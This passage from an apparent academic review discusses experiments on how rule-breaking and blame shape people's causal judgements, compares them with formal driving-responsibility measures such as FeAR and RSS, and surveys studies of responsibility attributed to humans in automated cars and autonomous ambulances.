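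All of this assumes that people answer the question about the cause. They may instead be reporting whom they blame, as Alicke thinks, or taking "caused the problem" to mean "is responsible for the problem". If so, we can learn little about causation from the experiments, though the results would still be relevant to juries.

Hitchcock and Knobe proposed separating the two readings with stories in which someone breaks a rule and the result is good, so there is nothing to blame anyone for. Kominsky and colleagues used such a story with 120 participants. Billy and Suzy log in to a central computer at the same time, which unexpectedly deletes emails containing either dangerous viruses or important customer information, depending on the version. People rated Billy as more of a cause when he was forbidden to log in (5.98 compared with 3.97), and this result did not depend reliably on which emails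 were deleted. Even when the deleted emails contained viruses, people rated Suzy as less of a cause if Billy had broken the rule (2.90 compared with 4.27).

The dice results are also hard to explain by blame, because nobody blames a dice roll. The best evidence against the blame reading is probably that people give rule-breakers lower causal ratings when either act alone is enough to produce the outcome. Someone who breaks a rule is more blameworthy, so if blame drove the judgement, the rating should be higher.

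But blame also seems to have some effect. Icard and colleagues found that breaking a rule raised a person's causal rating less in the one story with a good outcome, and they suggest that people are reluctant to credit wrongdoers with good results. *Following the FAD* reports that ordinary people's answers to several variations on a simple story did not match the theory in *Graded Causation and Defaults*. It proposes a repair based on the view that everyday causal statements are partly about responsibility.

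The result involving John's cocaine remains the hardest for an account based on norms alone to explain. Its defenders could reply that hiding cocaine breaks a further norm, which makes the whole journey more abnormal. That may be true, but if any disreputable fact about a driver can count as an abnormality, the account becomes hard to distinguish from the blame reading. This reply also would not help a traffic metric, since the rules of the road rarely depend on why someone is travelling, except in an emergency.

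Both readings could be right. Norms seem to affect causal judgements even when nobody is to blame, and blame can probably add to the effect. However, most of the evidence for norms comes from short stories about offices and games, whereas the study in which motive mattered used a car crash.

### Where people and the formal measures part

These experiments support the basic assumption that what a person should have done affects what people think that person caused. None of them compared people's ratings with FeAR scores or RSS verdicts, so they can't establish how well either measure matches ordinary judgement, but they suggest three places where a direct test would find differences.

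| Change | FeAR | People in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The other agent's default changes, but nobody's actions do | Score stays the same | Rating falls if the other is now breaking a rule and the outcome needs both |
| Either of two agents is enough to block a move | Each scores zero alone | Ratings near the middle of the scale, lower for a rule-breaker |
| The driver's motive changes | Score stays the same | Rating rises with a worse motive |

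The first difference matters most at junctions. If one road gains priority, people would probably see the driver on the other road as more of a cause, because the driver with priority is now less at fault. RSS checks each driver against that driver's own limits, so one driver's breach doesn't reduce another's responsibility.

Researchers could easily test the measures directly by showing people the same animated collision with the give-way line on one road, the other, or neither, asking how much each driver caused it, and comparing the answers with the measures' scores. They could also use the left-turn crash where Mobileye itself expects people to disagree with RSS. A mismatch would count against RSS's claim to match common sense, but it wouldn't prove a measure wrong, since engineers have good reasons to ignore a driver's motive.

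### Blaming the person in an automated car

The default move for someone supervising an automated car is to take over when the car makes a mistake. Niek Beckers and colleagues found in 2022 that people blame drivers of partly automated cars for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. People apparently hold these drivers to the default even when no driver could have met it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a driver a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator absorbs the blame for a system they hardly control.

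More automation doesn't always stop people from holding humans responsible. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) reviews earlier studies with mixed results. In one, people held humans less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. In another, people still assigned some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee the harm. In that case, people compare the move of getting into the car with an alternative.

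Drivers' own sense of responsibility is also hard to predict from their behaviour. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people drive a simulated two-way rural road. The car kept to 50 km/h and steered itself past slower traffic, but in every automated trial it headed towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to steer away. In one mode the driver and the automation steered together, and in the other the driver took control by turning the wheel firmly enough.

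After each trial, the drivers rated how responsible they felt from 1 to 10. George and colleagues expected higher ratings from drivers who took over more often or moved the car farther from the automation's planned path, but found no evidence of either link (*p* = 0.90 and 0.77). With only 24 drivers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and drivers might have taken "responsible" to mean having a duty, behaving well or causing the result. The researchers had also told the drivers to intervene if the car behaved unsafely, and ratings were fairly high in both modes.

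The planned path was also an awkward baseline. It led into a motorcyclist, so any careful driver should have departed from it by a large margin at that moment. Elsewhere on the road, the same departure might only have reflected a preference for leaving more room. Comparing the driver's path with a safe one at the moment of danger would better test whether people feel responsible for what they cause.

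Yamazoe and Yamaguchi asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine an autonomous ambulance whose crew did not have to use the steering wheel or pedals, and to say who would be most responsible if it crashed. Even so, 21 named the crew for ordinary driving and 19 for emergency driving. The others chose the manufacturer or driving system (8 and 9) or the fire department (5 and 6). Thirty gave the same answer for both kinds of driving, and 26 of those also assigned the same share of responsibility.

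This stability is surprising because the staff trusted the ambulance less in an emergency, and because a siren changes what everyone on the road should do. But the survey didn't describe a particular crash, so the staff had no other driver's conduct to consider. They also answered about both conditions in one questionnaire, which may have encouraged consistent answers. Their choices probably reflect their view of a crew's professional duty more than a judgement about who caused a crash. One of them wrote that the risk of drivers having to answer for crashes under automated control was reason enough to leave the automation off.
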